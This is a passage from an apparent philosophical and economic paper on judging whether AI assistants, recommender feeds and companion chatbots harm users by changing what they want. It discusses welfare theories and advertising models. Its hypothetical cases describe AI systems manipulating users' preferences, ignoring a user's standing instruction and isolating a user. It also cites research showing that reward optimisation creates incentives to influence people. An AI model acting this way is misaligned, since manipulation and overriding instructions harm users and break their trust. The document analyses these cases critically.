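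Discounting a preference also means discounting the harm of frustrating it. If the football fan's taste doesn't count, she gains nothing when the feed satisfies it, but she also loses nothing when the company takes it away. The implication is much worse for the poor. If hardship has taught a woman to want only a small plot of land, her wish for it is adaptive, so she would lose nothing if someone seized the land. Sen and Nussbaum can't have meant that. A more careful version would ignore such preferences when judging the process that produced them, but respect them when deciding how to treat the person now. This fits Terlazzo's two perspectives.

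### Would the preference survive knowledge of its origin?

A test of how a preference was formed can at least avoid circularity if it describes the process without referring to the person's interests. John Christman proposed such a test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). In his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and involve no self-deception.

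The fox probably fails Christman's test because he deceives himself. The dancer who became a teacher passes if she can look back on how her interests changed without wanting to undo the change. The wife in Friedman's example might fail because she was raised not to question obedience, although she endorses it now. Christman's test is better than tests based only on whether she approves of the preference, because it takes into account how the preference was formed.

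With Alice, the answer depends on when she attends to the influence. At the start she would have resisted it with horror, but at the end she approves of it. If the earlier Alice decides, the test gives the same result as the before-standard in her case and has the same trouble with education. If the later Alice decides, her approval may come from the influence under review. Christman's condition about inhibited reflection would exclude that approval only if the assistant had damaged her ability to reflect, but it may have left that ability intact and changed what she cares about when she reflects.

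Asking the person while her preferences are changing doesn't remove the difficulty. A recommender may change her through thousands of small steps, and she might see nothing to resist in any one of them. She might have refused if she had been shown all the steps in advance. Christman's conditions concern how a desire develops, which suggests looking at the whole process, but she can't do that until the process has already changed her.

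Telling someone where a preference came from may also be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In Colburn's cinema, a viewer who learns about the hidden advertisements may find independent reasons for wanting ice cream. That may be a genuine decision, but people are good at finding reasons for what they already want. A company could covertly produce a desire, disclose the method a year later and point out that most customers had kept the desire. Bob might say that he doesn't care why the recommender showed him conspiracy content, because he is glad he came across it. He would have kept his preference after learning its origin, though he might never have formed it if he had known at the time.

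If a person loses a desire when she learns where it came from, we have good reason to discount it, and we can apply this test without first deciding what is in her interests. If the desire survives, this is weaker evidence for the desire than losing it would be against it. She may also know exactly where a preference came from and still know very little about the alternatives.

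## Judging by what the person would want under ideal conditions

A person who knows little about the alternatives to her present life can be wrong about what is good for her, however she came to have her preferences. The idealised standard is meant to remove such errors by basing the judgement on what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well.

This standard corrects for mistakes the person made both before and after the influence. The earlier Alice may have been wrong about how a life of guilt-free fast food would feel, and the later Alice may be wrong about how the food affects her health. The standard can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which has the same numbers, without relying on which preferences came first. If Bob enjoys conspiracy content because he believes it, and it is false, he would lose interest once he knew the truth, so converting him harmed him.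 Diana would know, even while tired, how much better she feels after a workout, and she might then want the nudge.

The standard also seems hard to manipulate. A recommender can change what Bob wants, but not whether the conspiracy theories are true. If what a person would want under ideal conditions depended only on facts like this, one fixed function could rate her life both with and without the influence, and nobody could improve the rating by changing her.

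### From cognitive psychotherapy to the informed adviser

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asks which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments. Nobody may sway her with prestige, loaded language, rewards or punishments. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child might lose the fear by often recalling how rarely dogs bite. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would not. Some desires acquired early may resist any amount of information, which makes them rational by his definition. An influence that instils a desire deeply enough could therefore make that desire pass his test.

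Brandt himself preferred to measure welfare by happiness rather than define it as the satisfaction of rational desires. He thought desires change too much over a lifetime for anyone to say what it would mean to satisfy them as far as possible. His example is a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Nobody planning for the boy's lifelong welfare would give that wish much weight.

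The economist John Harsanyi kept preferences as the measure of welfare. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A patient who reaches for a bottle of poison, thinking it is medicine, has a manifest preference for the bottle and a true preference for the medicine. Harsanyi also excludes malice, envy and other antisocial preferences, but on moral grounds, since such preferences need not involve any mistake.

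Asking only what a person would want if fully informed can give odd answers. A fully informed Alice would not want a guide to nutrition, since she would already know everything in it, but the actual Alice might badly need one. Peter Railton avoids this in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed version of him, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. Lonnie-Plus is like an adviser who knows everything about Lonnie and will share whatever happens to him.

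In AI research, the best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI system to act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so a helper who understood him would hand him box B. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole rather than one person's welfare. Yudkowsky also adds people's wishes about their own character to the corrections that Brandt and Harsanyi make. "Coherent" refers to a safeguard under which the system should act only where the extrapolated wishes agree.

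### What a fully informed Alice would want

To apply the standard to Alice, we have to start from her actual state of mind at some point and correct it. The table shows one plausible way the corrections could go if we start from her state of mind when she asked for help, and one if we start from her state of mind after the assistant had influenced her.

| What she learns | Starting from the earlier Alice | Starting from the later Alice |
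|---|---|---|
| The medical risks of each diet | She stays concerned | Her concern returns if the assistant misled her, but not if she knew the risks and had stopped minding |
| How a life of fast food without guilt feels | Her horror softens | No change |
| How it would feel to keep her resolution for ten years | She expects it to become easier | She finds it less grim than she supposed |
| What years of illness would be like | She is more determined to avoid them | She may start to mind, or still think the food worth it |

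If the assistant deceived Alice, both informed versions of her would probably want her to eat reasonably well and worry less, so the influence harmed her by either one's judgment. The standard works best in cases like this, which include many complaints about misleading products.

On the harder reading, in which the later Alice knows the risks and no longer minds them, the columns may come closer without meeting. Suppose the earlier Alice cares about looking after herself, whether or not neglect would bother her, while the later Alice cares mainly about feeling at ease. Both can know that her diet raises her chance of heart disease by a certain amount and still disagree about whether a relaxed life is worth it. If $W^*$ is welfare by a person's informed preferences, the same split comes back:

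$$W^*_{\text{before}}(L_0)>W^*_{\text{before}}(L_1),\qquad W^*_{\text{after}}(L_1)>W^*_{\text{after}}(L_0).$$

The assistant has then changed the outcome of the idealisation by changing its starting point.

Railton's adviser can make the disagreement seem worse than it is, because the advice changes with Alice's circumstances even though the adviser's values may stay the same. Asked today, an informed Alice might advise leaving the later Alice alone, since bringing back her old worries would hurt and might do little good. Asked at the start, the same adviser might have recommended cooking lessons. To find out whether the assistant harmed Alice, we should ask the adviser to compare the two whole lives from the moment the soothing began, so that any remaining disagreement is about values.

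One option is always to start from the earlier self. This improves the before-standard, because the earlier self no longer has to guess. Charlie might want help in questioning his habits of thought if he understood what they were doing to him. But a pupil who learned every fact about a subject she dislikes might still not want to become someone who loves it. We would then still be judging her education by the character she had before it changed her. Starting from the later self avoids this problem, but lets the influencer choose the starting point.

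### Ideals that do not converge

The two informed Alices may disagree because, as Bykvist argues, what people want when they have all the facts still depends on their character. A defender of the ideal-conditions view can reply that each Alice should also be told how her attitudes would change if she got what she wanted. A bachelor who wants to marry might learn that, once married, he would not favour being married, and then ask what the point of marrying would be. Bykvist grants that this settles the matter for people who want to be married only if they will go on wanting it. But someone who thinks marriage sacred may consider it worth entering whether or not he will like it, so learning that he will be dissatisfied need not change his mind. The earlier Alice's wish to look after herself may likewise be an ideal that does not depend on what she will want later.

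Convergence can also be guaranteed by defining ideal desires as those a person would have if she knew all the facts about what is worth wanting and cared only about what is objectively desirable. All her possible selves would then want the same things. Bykvist objects that this makes the ideal desires "an idle wheel", because a person's good would be whatever is objectively desirable in her life, and her ideal desires would follow it without helping to determine it. They also could not break ties. If teaching in Oxford and playing the fiddle in Sweden are equally desirable, the idealised self is indifferent between them, though one might suit the actual person much better.

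This leaves the defender with an awkward choice. If idealizing Alice means only giving her more facts, the two Alices may still disagree. Giving them the same values as well would make them agree, but only because the choice of values had already decided the question. Partial agreement might still be useful. If every informed version of Alice would reject a particular trick, we could condemn it without settling how they should rank everything else.

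### Whether one mind can compare the lives

Even one starting point may not give a definite answer. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), asks how an idealised person could come to know what all her possible lives are like. Descriptions will not be enough if some things can be known only by living through them. If she instead lives each life in turn, she will remember the first during the second, and the memory will change the experience. For example, living in an Amish community with vivid memories of the city is different from growing up there without knowing any other life.

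The idealized person could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that someone suddenly flooded with conflicting memories could rank those lives well, or that only one way of reacting to the memories would be rational. He also suggests that, with so much greater awareness, she might see an ordinary human life much as we see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead.

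Connie Rosati similarly argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that fully appreciating a life may require the traits of the person who lives it, and that some traits exclude others. An adviser who lacks those traits misses part of what the life offers. If she acquired them all, she might become so different that the actual person would have no reason to defer to her. In Alice's case, the adviser has to know both what it is like to mind the risks and what it is like not to. She can remember each state, but she must either mind the risks or not when she ranks the two lives, and that may determine her ranking.

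These objections are strongest against claims about perfect information and very different lives. People compare parts of their own lives with some success. Someone who has eaten well for five years and badly for five can usefully compare the two, though her memory is fallible and she is older now. A modest standard could rely on such judgments and accept that some comparisons have no answer. It would help more with choosing a diet than with choosing between Oxford and the fiddle, and it would help least when the influence has thoroughly changed a person's character.

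### Giving the ideal preferences to a machine

A developer who was sure which preferences were right could train a system to satisfy them. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged-reward objective. It works like the initial-reward objective, but scores every step by one chosen reward function, $R_{\theta^*}$, instead of the person's initial one.

They list Yudkowsky's proposal and methods that correct for people's cognitive biases as implicitly using an objective like this. They find nothing wrong with the objective if the chosen function leads to good behaviour, but choosing that function requires a normative judgment.

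A system can also follow the privileged preferences and leave the person with different ones. Suppose Derek, fully informed, would know that he was going to hate being a poet and would still put poetry first. His ambition to be a poet is then $\theta^*$, and the system makes him a poet and keeps him one, just as it did under the initial-reward objective. Carroll and colleagues use Derek's case to show that optimising even a privileged reward can create an incentive to influence the person away from it. A person may be able to reach the states of the world that $\theta^*$ ranks highest only by ceasing to hold $\theta^*$.

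Railton could reply that his adviser would consider what Derek comes to want as well as what happens in the world, and might refuse to put him through the change. A model that let people score changes of preference could answer part of the objection, but not all of it. An informed self might decide that the change was worthwhile overall, and following the standard would then mean influencing the person away from $\theta^*$. An informed Alice who cared enough about her health might even approve of an assistant frightening her actual self with a false story. The assistant would then be overriding both the earlier and the later Alice on behalf of a hypothetical, informed Alice.

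No one can consult this idealized person either. Carroll and colleagues limit their analysis to cognitive states that a person could reach, and observe that the states people aspire to may not be among them. One advantage of the ideal standard is that a company cannot directly manipulate a fully informed Alice. But the company also can't ask her what she wants, so it has to estimate, and it may prefer the estimate that suits its business. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes criticisms about whether informed preferences exist, whether they can be reconstructed, and what value they have. A developer needs good answers to all three. Even if there is a fact about what an informed Alice would want, a language model's estimate of it may be wrong.

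### Which corrections are legitimate

Idealisation also changes what a person wants. If the real Alice underwent cognitive psychotherapy, weeks of vivid and repeated exposure to chosen facts would influence her thoroughly. What she ended up wanting could depend on how those facts were presented. Vivid, accurate footage of heart surgery might put her off fast food, and an equally vivid and accurate reminder of how much she enjoys it might bring the craving back. Telling her that one person in ten falls ill may affect her differently from telling her that nine in ten stay well.

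Brandt bans prestige, loaded language and rewards to keep out improper pressure. But real therapy often works through encouragement, and some people see a fact clearly only when someone they trust insists on it. Yudkowsky's procedure includes becoming more the person one wishes to be, so an assistant that had already changed those wishes would have changed the procedure. Someone has to decide which steps such a procedure should include. Philosophers who test how a preference was formed face a similar choice, but here it concerns a hypothetical history.

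Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) gives the actual person a say in which ideal conditions count. Roughly, what she would care about under ideal conditions bears on her good only if she would accept, in ordinary circumstances suitable for reflection, that those conditions matter. This prevents an adviser from claiming authority through a procedure that means nothing to her. Whether this requirement protects her from influence depends on what the influence has changed. The later Alice may no longer mind the risks and still think that good medical evidence should count, in which case her approval of the procedure is independent of the assistant. But if the assistant has also taught her to distrust doctors and consult only how she feels, asking her which corrections to accept will not undo its influence.

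### Fit with the rest of a person's attitudes

Welfare economists have looked for a more practical correction. People's choices can depend on irrelevant details, such as where a cafeteria puts the cake, so many economists try to recover the preferences people would show without such errors, a method called preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a shell of faulty psychology. They argue that economists assume this inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks.

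Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, questions this criticism in *On the Econ within* (2016). He describes someone who cares about her health, sometimes binges on sugar and regrets it at once. We can work out from her other attitudes that she would rather have fruit, without supposing that a rational agent is hidden inside her.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defines a person's purified preferences as those she would have if she were fully structurally rational but otherwise as close as possible to her actual self. Structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together, not how she formed them. For example, she is structurally irrational if she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes the choice is up to her, but does not intend to choose the fruit. If she intends to eat the cake, the smallest change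 that would make her rational is to replace that intention with an intention to choose the fruit.

The definition requires much less than full information, since nobody has to live every possible life or know what is objectively desirable. One difficulty is explaining why satisfying preferences that a person doesn't have should benefit her. Beck answers that purified preferences are evidence about her welfare, not what her welfare consists in. Another difficulty is that several coherent versions of her may be equally close. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, doubts the whole project, partly because people's attitudes are often fuzzy and the standard economic model treats them as precise.

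The method works well for the earlier Alice. Suppose she craves fast food but has four attitudes that oppose the craving: an intention to stay healthy, regret after each order, pride in her cooking and a wish to keep up with an active friend. She can become coherent by dropping only the craving. Now suppose that a year with the assistant leaves her comfortable after each order, bored by cooking and indifferent to her friend's hikes, but still intending to stay healthy. If we count each attitude equally, the smallest change that makes her coherent is to drop that intention. The method would have corrected the assistant's influence if it had been slight, but because it changed most of her attitudes, the method removes the one that still opposes the craving. Beck leaves open how to weigh attitudes, and giving the intention more weight could reverse the result. But someone would have to justify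 the extra weight without appealing to what the later Alice cares about.

Beck himself describes this limitation in *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026). Choosing between preferences by their fit with a person's other attitudes requires those attitudes to remain unchanged. Moving the cake in a cafeteria probably doesn't change them, since it wouldn't make someone give up training for a marathon. Banning cars from a city centre might. People in Ljubljana protested when the city announced such a plan but largely approved once it was in place. Some may have learned that their fears were unfounded. But living in the car-free centre could also have changed how much they liked being outdoors or valued a fast journey, and then each preference would fit the attitudes they held at the time. Appealing to a person's deeper values has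 the same problem if the intervention changes those too.

The article is about public policy, but its argument depends on how many attitudes an intervention changes, not how many people it affects. A shopping site's default delivery option changes few attitudes, as in the cake example. A companion chatbot that someone talks to for hours a day could change many, as in the car-free city example, even if that person is its only user.

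Where no context is clearly misleading, the article proposes treating the person's preferences as a range instead of looking for one true preference. Suppose an energy-saving appliance offers an even chance of gaining €1,500 or losing €1,000. Before the government makes such appliances compulsory, a buyer counts losses double, so the gamble is worth −€250 to her. Afterwards she counts gains and losses equally, so it is worth +€250. Her preferences alone can't show whether the rule benefits her. Economists may use other evidence about her welfare to choose a figure within the range, but not outside it, because that would impose a verdict she would reject in every context.

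For Bob, the method's result depends heavily on whether his conversion involved a mistake. If he likes the content because he believes falsehoods, the method excludes his later ratings as misinformed. If he knows the content is false and has come to love it anyway, the method keeps both sets of ratings. In that second case, converting him instead of leaving him alone is worth between −330 and +600 over three steps, assuming the two scales can be compared. That range is consistent with almost any verdict, so deciding the case would require evidence that does not come from his preferences.

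## Standards of welfare that do not depend on preferences

If a person's preferences can't settle whether an influence harmed her, one could look instead at how her life feels, what she is able to do, or how many options she has. Each of these standards scores lives by a rule that stays the same whatever she comes to want. The same rule can therefore be used to score her life with and without the influence, as the definition of harm requires. Because the rule is fixed, a system can improve her score only by changing her life.

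Suppose Erin has talked to a companion chatbot for several hours a day for two years. Before that, she saw friends most weeks and played the violin in an amateur group. She has lost touch with most of those friends, can no longer keep up with the group's music and finds it tiring to talk to strangers. She is content, prefers her life as it is and would say so in any survey. Without the chatbot, she would have kept seeing her friends and playing the violin, and would have been slightly less content.

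### How the life feels

On a hedonist theory, Erin's welfare is the pleasure in her life minus the pain. If $h_L(t)$ is how pleasant her experience is at time $t$ in life $L$, with negative values for unpleasant experience, then

$$W(L)=\int h_L(t)\,dt.$$

Researchers could estimate this by asking users how they feel at random moments, including when the app is closed. Asking whether they are satisfied with the chatbot or with their lives would not work, because people answer such questions by their current standards.

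Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, describes a diner who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but prefers steak by the time the day arrives. She ranks everything, including which tastes to have, by the pleasure it gives her. She can therefore compare all four combinations of meal and taste on a scale that her change of taste does not affect. Voorhoeve uses the case to show that a change in what someone likes causes no difficulty as long as her view of which likings are worth having stays the same. A hedonist theory applies the diner's scale to everyone, whether or not they accept it.

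By this measure, the chatbot has so far benefited Erin. Losing her friends harms her only if it causes her pain, now or later. If the company closes the service when she is sixty and she has nobody to call, her loneliness will count as harm. Similarly, a recommender that shortens a user's attention span harms her only if she ends up more bored or frustrated.

But a system can produce pleasant feelings as easily as desires. Alice's assistant produced them when it soothed her. A hedonist can answer that this is not circular, because the soothing gave Alice some of what was good for her without changing what was good for her. If the calm lasted and she never fell ill, she was better off. This answer is consistent, but it offers no protection against being made easy to please. If a developer trained a chatbot on its users' moods, training would favour steering Erin away from anything that made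 her anxious, which might include concerts and difficult friends. Measuring mood also relies on what she reports, and two years with a chatbot might change how she describes a feeling as well as the feeling itself.

### What the person is able to do

Under an objective list theory, losing friendships and musical skill can be bad for Erin even if she doesn't miss them. Whether she is worse off overall then depends on how much weight her contentment gets. The capability approach, which Sen and Nussbaum developed partly because deprived people are often content, measures whether Erin could have friends rather than how many she has.

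London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use this approach to model when an AI system benefits someone. A person has resources $x$ and characteristics $c$, such as her health and skills, and lives under social conditions $s$. By using her resources in some way $f$, she achieves a set of "functionings", meaning things she does or is, such as reading or being safely housed:

$$b=f(x;s,c).$$

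Her freedom $Q$ contains every $b$ she could achieve. A function $r$ rates each of these by the access it gives her to fundamental capabilities. Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, affiliation, play and practical reason. The person's "real freedom" contains only the options that reach a minimum $\theta$ on every capability:

$$Q^*=\{b\in Q : r(b)\succeq\theta\}.$$

An interaction is morally permissible only if it leaves $Q^*$ non-empty. Neither $r$ nor $\theta$ depends on what the user wants, so making her stop wanting friends doesn't help a chatbot meet this condition.

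For Erin, the verdict depends on whether she has given up friendship or lost the ability to have it. London and Heidari accept that people may choose to live below a minimum if they could do otherwise, like someone who works very long hours because she loves her job. If Erin could ring her old friends tomorrow and be welcome, the chatbot has not violated the condition, at least with respect to friendship. If she can no longer make or keep a friend, it probably has. Researchers would therefore have to test over years what users can do, such as whether they can hold a conversation with a stranger or finish a long article. The model assesses a person only at the time of an interaction, and Erin might fall below the minimum gradually, without any single evening with the chatbot being responsible.

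The minimum depends on $c$, so that we do not hold someone with a profound disability to a level she cannot reach. This could reintroduce the circularity. If we recalculated $\theta$ after Erin's social skills had declined, the minimum might decline with them, and the chatbot would have lowered the standard by which we judge it. To prevent this, we would have to keep the minimum that applied to her before the decline.

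London and Heidari also require an interaction to respect the person's own idea of a good life. Let $v$ rate functionings by her considered goals, and let $M(Q,v)$ be the best lives open to her, meaning those that no other available life beats. After the interaction, her new freedom $Q'$ must contain something at least as good as each of them:

$$\forall b\in M(Q,v)\;\exists b'\in Q'\;\bigl(v(b')\succeq v(b)\bigr).$$

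Losing the violin probably violates this condition by the goals Erin had two years ago, but not by those she has now. The model gives no way to choose between the two, because London and Heidari hold $v$ fixed and leave changes in values to later work. This matters for ordinary users because, once someone is above all the minimums, London and Heidari assess further effects by $v$. The verdict for most people in comfortable circumstances therefore depends on their goals.

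Bykvist's contradiction also affects any theory that lets preferences break ties between equally good lives. Suppose the chatbot had led Erin to give up the violin but taught her to write fiction, and a list rated the two lives as equal. If her preferences break the tie, and they depend on which life she leads, we again get two conflicting rankings. A theory could leave such ties unbroken, but without agreed weights for the different goods, many pairs of lives could not be compared at all, even as equals. If each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would move in the same direction, allowing a comparison without weights, in only one case in 512.

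### Who writes the list

Erin might object that nobody asked her what should be on the list. She likes her life, and someone else has decided that friendship matters more than she thinks it does.

Judging that Erin is worse off does not entitle anyone to take the chatbot away. London and Heidari allow people to override a competent adult's choice only under narrow conditions. Their example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go and has no time to explain, and pulling him off does little harm. In Erin's case there is time to explain, and she may already know everything she would be told. The judgement might still be a good reason to design the next chatbot differently.

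Voorhoeve replies to the charge of paternalism by questioning whether preference-based measures respect people's own views any better. He imagines Paul, a struggling artist, who rates his present life at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Paul rates a life as a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3, but if he became that banker he would rate it at 1. The diagonal view counts becoming a banker as an improvement, from 0.8 to 1, against his present wishes. The before-standard counts turning the banker back into an artist as an improvement, against his later wishes. Averaging the two sets of preferences by how long Paul holds each doesn't avoid the problem. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, the average implies that he would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, although as a banker he sees no value in them. Each of these measures overrides Paul's views at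 some point, so doing so is not a fault peculiar to a list.

For questions of justice, Voorhoeve suggests a public standard of welfare made up of goods that people with very different values can recognise as important. His examples include health, leisure, wealth, developing one's capacities, success in one's main endeavours and leading the life one wants with family and friends. He adds whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes and aims they want to have.

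By this standard, Erin has lost some of her developed capacities. It is harder to say whether she has the life she wants with family and friends, because she now wants so little involvement with them. Several goods on the list refer to what a person wants, so applying them still requires deciding which preferences to use. Voorhoeve's reply answers the charge that lists are uniquely paternalistic, but it does not show how much each good should count. He also sets aside changes produced by coercion or by subverting someone's thinking, and allows that in those cases the person's earlier preferences may be the right ones to use.

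A public list is also vulnerable to influence, because its authority comes from being accepted by people with different values. One chatbot can't alter that acceptance by changing what Erin values, but an industry that changed what most people value might eventually change which goods they would agree to include.

### What the person can choose

The economist Robert Sugden proposes valuing people's opportunities instead of using a list. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005), he doubts that people always have stable preferences for economists to discover. He cites an experiment in which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec played people an annoying sound. They asked each person whether she would hear it again for a sum taken from the first three digits of her social security number, and then asked for the lowest payment she would accept. Everyone knew what the sound was like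 and where the first sum had come from. Yet people whose numbers were above the median asked for 60% more than the others, so their answers may not reflect any true price.

Sugden argues that people can still consistently value the opportunity to act on whatever preferences they have at the time. On a hot day, he buys a cold sweet drink that he would not have chosen if the shop had put it on a lower shelf. He usually dislikes sweet drinks, but he is glad to have been able to buy this one. His formal rule compares two menus, $R$ and $S$:

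$$R\ge^* S \iff \forall y\in S\;\exists z\in R\;(z\ge^* y).$$

Here $z\ge^* y$ means that $z$ is at least as good as $y$ by every preference the person might have. Menu $R$ is at least as good as menu $S$ if, for each option $y$ in $S$, $R$ contains some $z$ with $z\ge^* y$. The comparison stays the same if her preference changes from one of these to another.

For a recommender, this standard would measure what users can find and how easily they can change the settings or leave. A feed would reduce a user's opportunities if it made documentaries impossible to find, but not if it only made her stop wanting them. Bob's conversion would not count as a loss if everything he used to watch is still available.

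In Erin's case, too, the chatbot's effect on her preferences does not count against it. She has lost some options, since her friends no longer invite her and she can't play at her old level, but she has gained company at three in the morning. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, objects that Sugden's criterion can compare two menus of options only when one contains everything in the other. Erin's old and new menus each contain something the other lacks, so the criterion cannot rank them. Counting options would be a poor substitute, because a thousand football clips may offer less real choice than ten different kinds of programme. Fumagalli adds that the variety of a menu is hard to measure without information about people's preferences, which Sugden wanted to avoid using.

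In a 2021 reply to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden says that opportunity is not part of welfare. A thirty-year-old can prefer a larger pension without knowing whether at eighty she will want to spend it on a cruise or a home for stray dogs. Similarly, citizens can want institutions that give them more opportunity without agreeing on what makes a life go well. This is a reasonable basis for economic policy, but it leaves open whether Erin's life is going well.

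The criterion also has a strange implication for Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests. In Sugden's analysis, an opportunity to restrict one's own future choices has no value, so the assistant took nothing of value from her when it ignored the instruction. Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objects that Sugden's "responsible person", who never wants such restrictions, is not a convincing role model. In a reply with the same title, Sugden accepts that the criterion may need amending for cases such as addictive products, but considers them exceptional. Such cases may be rare in a supermarket but more common among products that people use for hours a day and often wish they used less.

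*Taking psychology seriously* calls the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient, because it takes too little from psychology. The criterion also leaves out people who never used the product. Sugden concedes that his book does not consider how preferences can spread. In his example, a new hypermarket changes its customers' tastes, and the change spreads to other residents who did not choose it. Companion chatbots might affect Erin's friends similarly if enough people around them stopped going out.

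### What engagement can still show

Sugden values markets because they supply whatever people want and will pay for, whatever their reasons. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (August 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about AI systems that shape what people want. The more power such a system has over preferences, the less we can learn about welfare from engagement and purchases, and the more its developers should have to provide: disclosure, ways to contest and reverse its effects, evidence that people endorse the result on reflection, and independent measures of well-being. Engagement should never be the only measure of welfare for a system that adapts to its users.

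The paper offers no data and no formula for how far to discount engagement, but probability theory supports the basic idea. Engagement $E$ is evidence of benefit $B$ only to the extent that

$$\frac{P(E\mid B)}{P(E\mid \text{not }B)}>1.$$

If a system can keep people engaged whether or not it benefits them, this ratio approaches 1 and engagement shows almost nothing.

Some of the requirements would help Erin more than others. She already endorses her life on reflection, and telling her how the chatbot works might not change her mind. Reversibility is more informative, because researchers can check, without relying on what she now wants, whether she could recover her friendships and skills. For a measure independent of preferences, the paper scores relationships separately from emotional well-being and sets a minimum that includes protection from severe isolation. It also denies that extra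 entertainment or convenience automatically makes up for the loss of irreplaceable relationships. If Erin fell below that minimum, the chatbot would fail, however content she was. A developer who tracked only her mood would report a success, so the choice of independent measure needs as much justification as the decision to use one.

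## Combining standpoints or requiring them to agree

We could judge an influence from several standpoints, instead of choosing one, and see whether they agree. If what the assistant did was bad by both Alice's earlier and later preferences, nobody would have to decide which of them has authority. Economists tried this with advertising in the 1970s and got a surprisingly strong result.

### Advertising judged by both sets of tastes

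In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman study advertising that changes what people like. They judge it first by buyers' tastes before the advertising and then by the tastes it gave them, and they count the seller's profit as part of social welfare. They conclude that a market produces too much of this advertising even when it is judged by the later tastes.

A small example shows why. Suppose a firm is the only seller of a soft drink, which costs it €2 a litre to make. Its one customer would pay $10-q$ euros a litre for a little more once she has $q$ litres. The firm's most profitable price is €6, and she buys four litres. An advertising campaign then raises what she would pay to $12-q$. The best price is now €7, and she buys five litres. Her surplus is what the drink is worth to her minus what she pays. For the first purchase, by her earlier tastes, it is

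$$\int_0^4 (10-q)\,dq-4\times 6=8.$$

The other surpluses follow in the same way.

| | Four litres at €6 | Five litres at €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes before the campaign | 8 | 2.5 |
| Her tastes after the campaign | 16 | 12.5 |

The campaign leaves her €5.50 worse off judged by her earlier tastes and €3.50 worse off judged by her later ones. The firm earns €9 more before paying for the campaign. If the campaign costs €7, the firm gains €2 and runs it, although she and the firm together lose €3.50 judged by her earlier tastes and €1.50 judged by her later ones.

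The fifth litre is the only thing the campaign adds to the economy. It is worth €5.50 by the earlier tastes or €7.50 by the later ones and costs €2 to make, so the gain is at most €5.50, less than the campaign cost. The firm advertises anyway because it also collects an extra €1 on each of the four litres she would have bought without the campaign. That €4 simply moves from her to the firm. For a small increase in advertising, the value of the extra output hardly depends on which tastes we use, so by either standard

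$$\Delta W\approx\Delta\Pi-Q_0\,\Delta P,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change in social welfare, $\Delta\Pi$ the change in profit, $Q_0$ the quantity she bought before and $\Delta P$ the rise in price. A firm goes on adding advertising until a little more would no longer raise its profit. At that point $\Delta\Pi$ is zero, and if the last bit of advertising still raised the price, welfare would have been higher with less of it.

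The two standpoints agree only because the price rose. If it had stayed at €6, she would have bought six litres, losing €2 by her earlier tastes and gaining €2 by her later ones. A free feed looks more like this case, unless it burdens its users in some other way, such as by showing them more adverts.

It also depends on using the same tastes to rate both purchases. Her surplus actually rises from 8, felt with her old tastes, to 12.5, felt with her new ones, so she is better off on Bykvist's diagonal view. The table has the same pattern as the grid behind his contradiction, in which a person prefers one life whichever she leads, but favours the other life more when leading it than she favours the first when leading that. Dixit and Norman in effect side with Dominance.

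Their choice is reasonable if the campaign only makes her willing to pay more, but less so if she now enjoys each glass more. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, points out that their results assume advertising gives people no utility directly. Goddard discusses a study of Australian meat advertising by Alston, Chalfant and Piggott that drops this assumption. The change made the estimated loss to consumers more than ten times as large, enough to turn a net social benefit into a net loss, although one might expect it to favour the advertisers.

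Dixit and Norman (1979) published a short reply to criticism under the same title as their article. They were probably replying to a comment that Franklin Fisher and John McGowan published that year. The comment is collected in the Edward Elgar collection *The Economics of Advertising*. Fisher and McGowan stressed that people may value the prestige that advertising gives a product. The diagonal comparison counts this kind of gain.

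### More than one buyer

The reply predates Shapiro (1980), whose comment, also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, raises a different problem. He argues that the analysis fails with more than one consumer, because it assumes that the people who bought the product before the advertising are the ones who value it most afterwards.

Suppose Gita would pay €10 for a jacket and Hugo would pay €5, and each jacket costs €2 to make. The seller makes the most profit by charging €10 and selling only to Gita. A €7 campaign then raises what Hugo would pay to €20 but does not change Gita's tastes. The seller now makes the most profit by charging €20 and selling only to Hugo.

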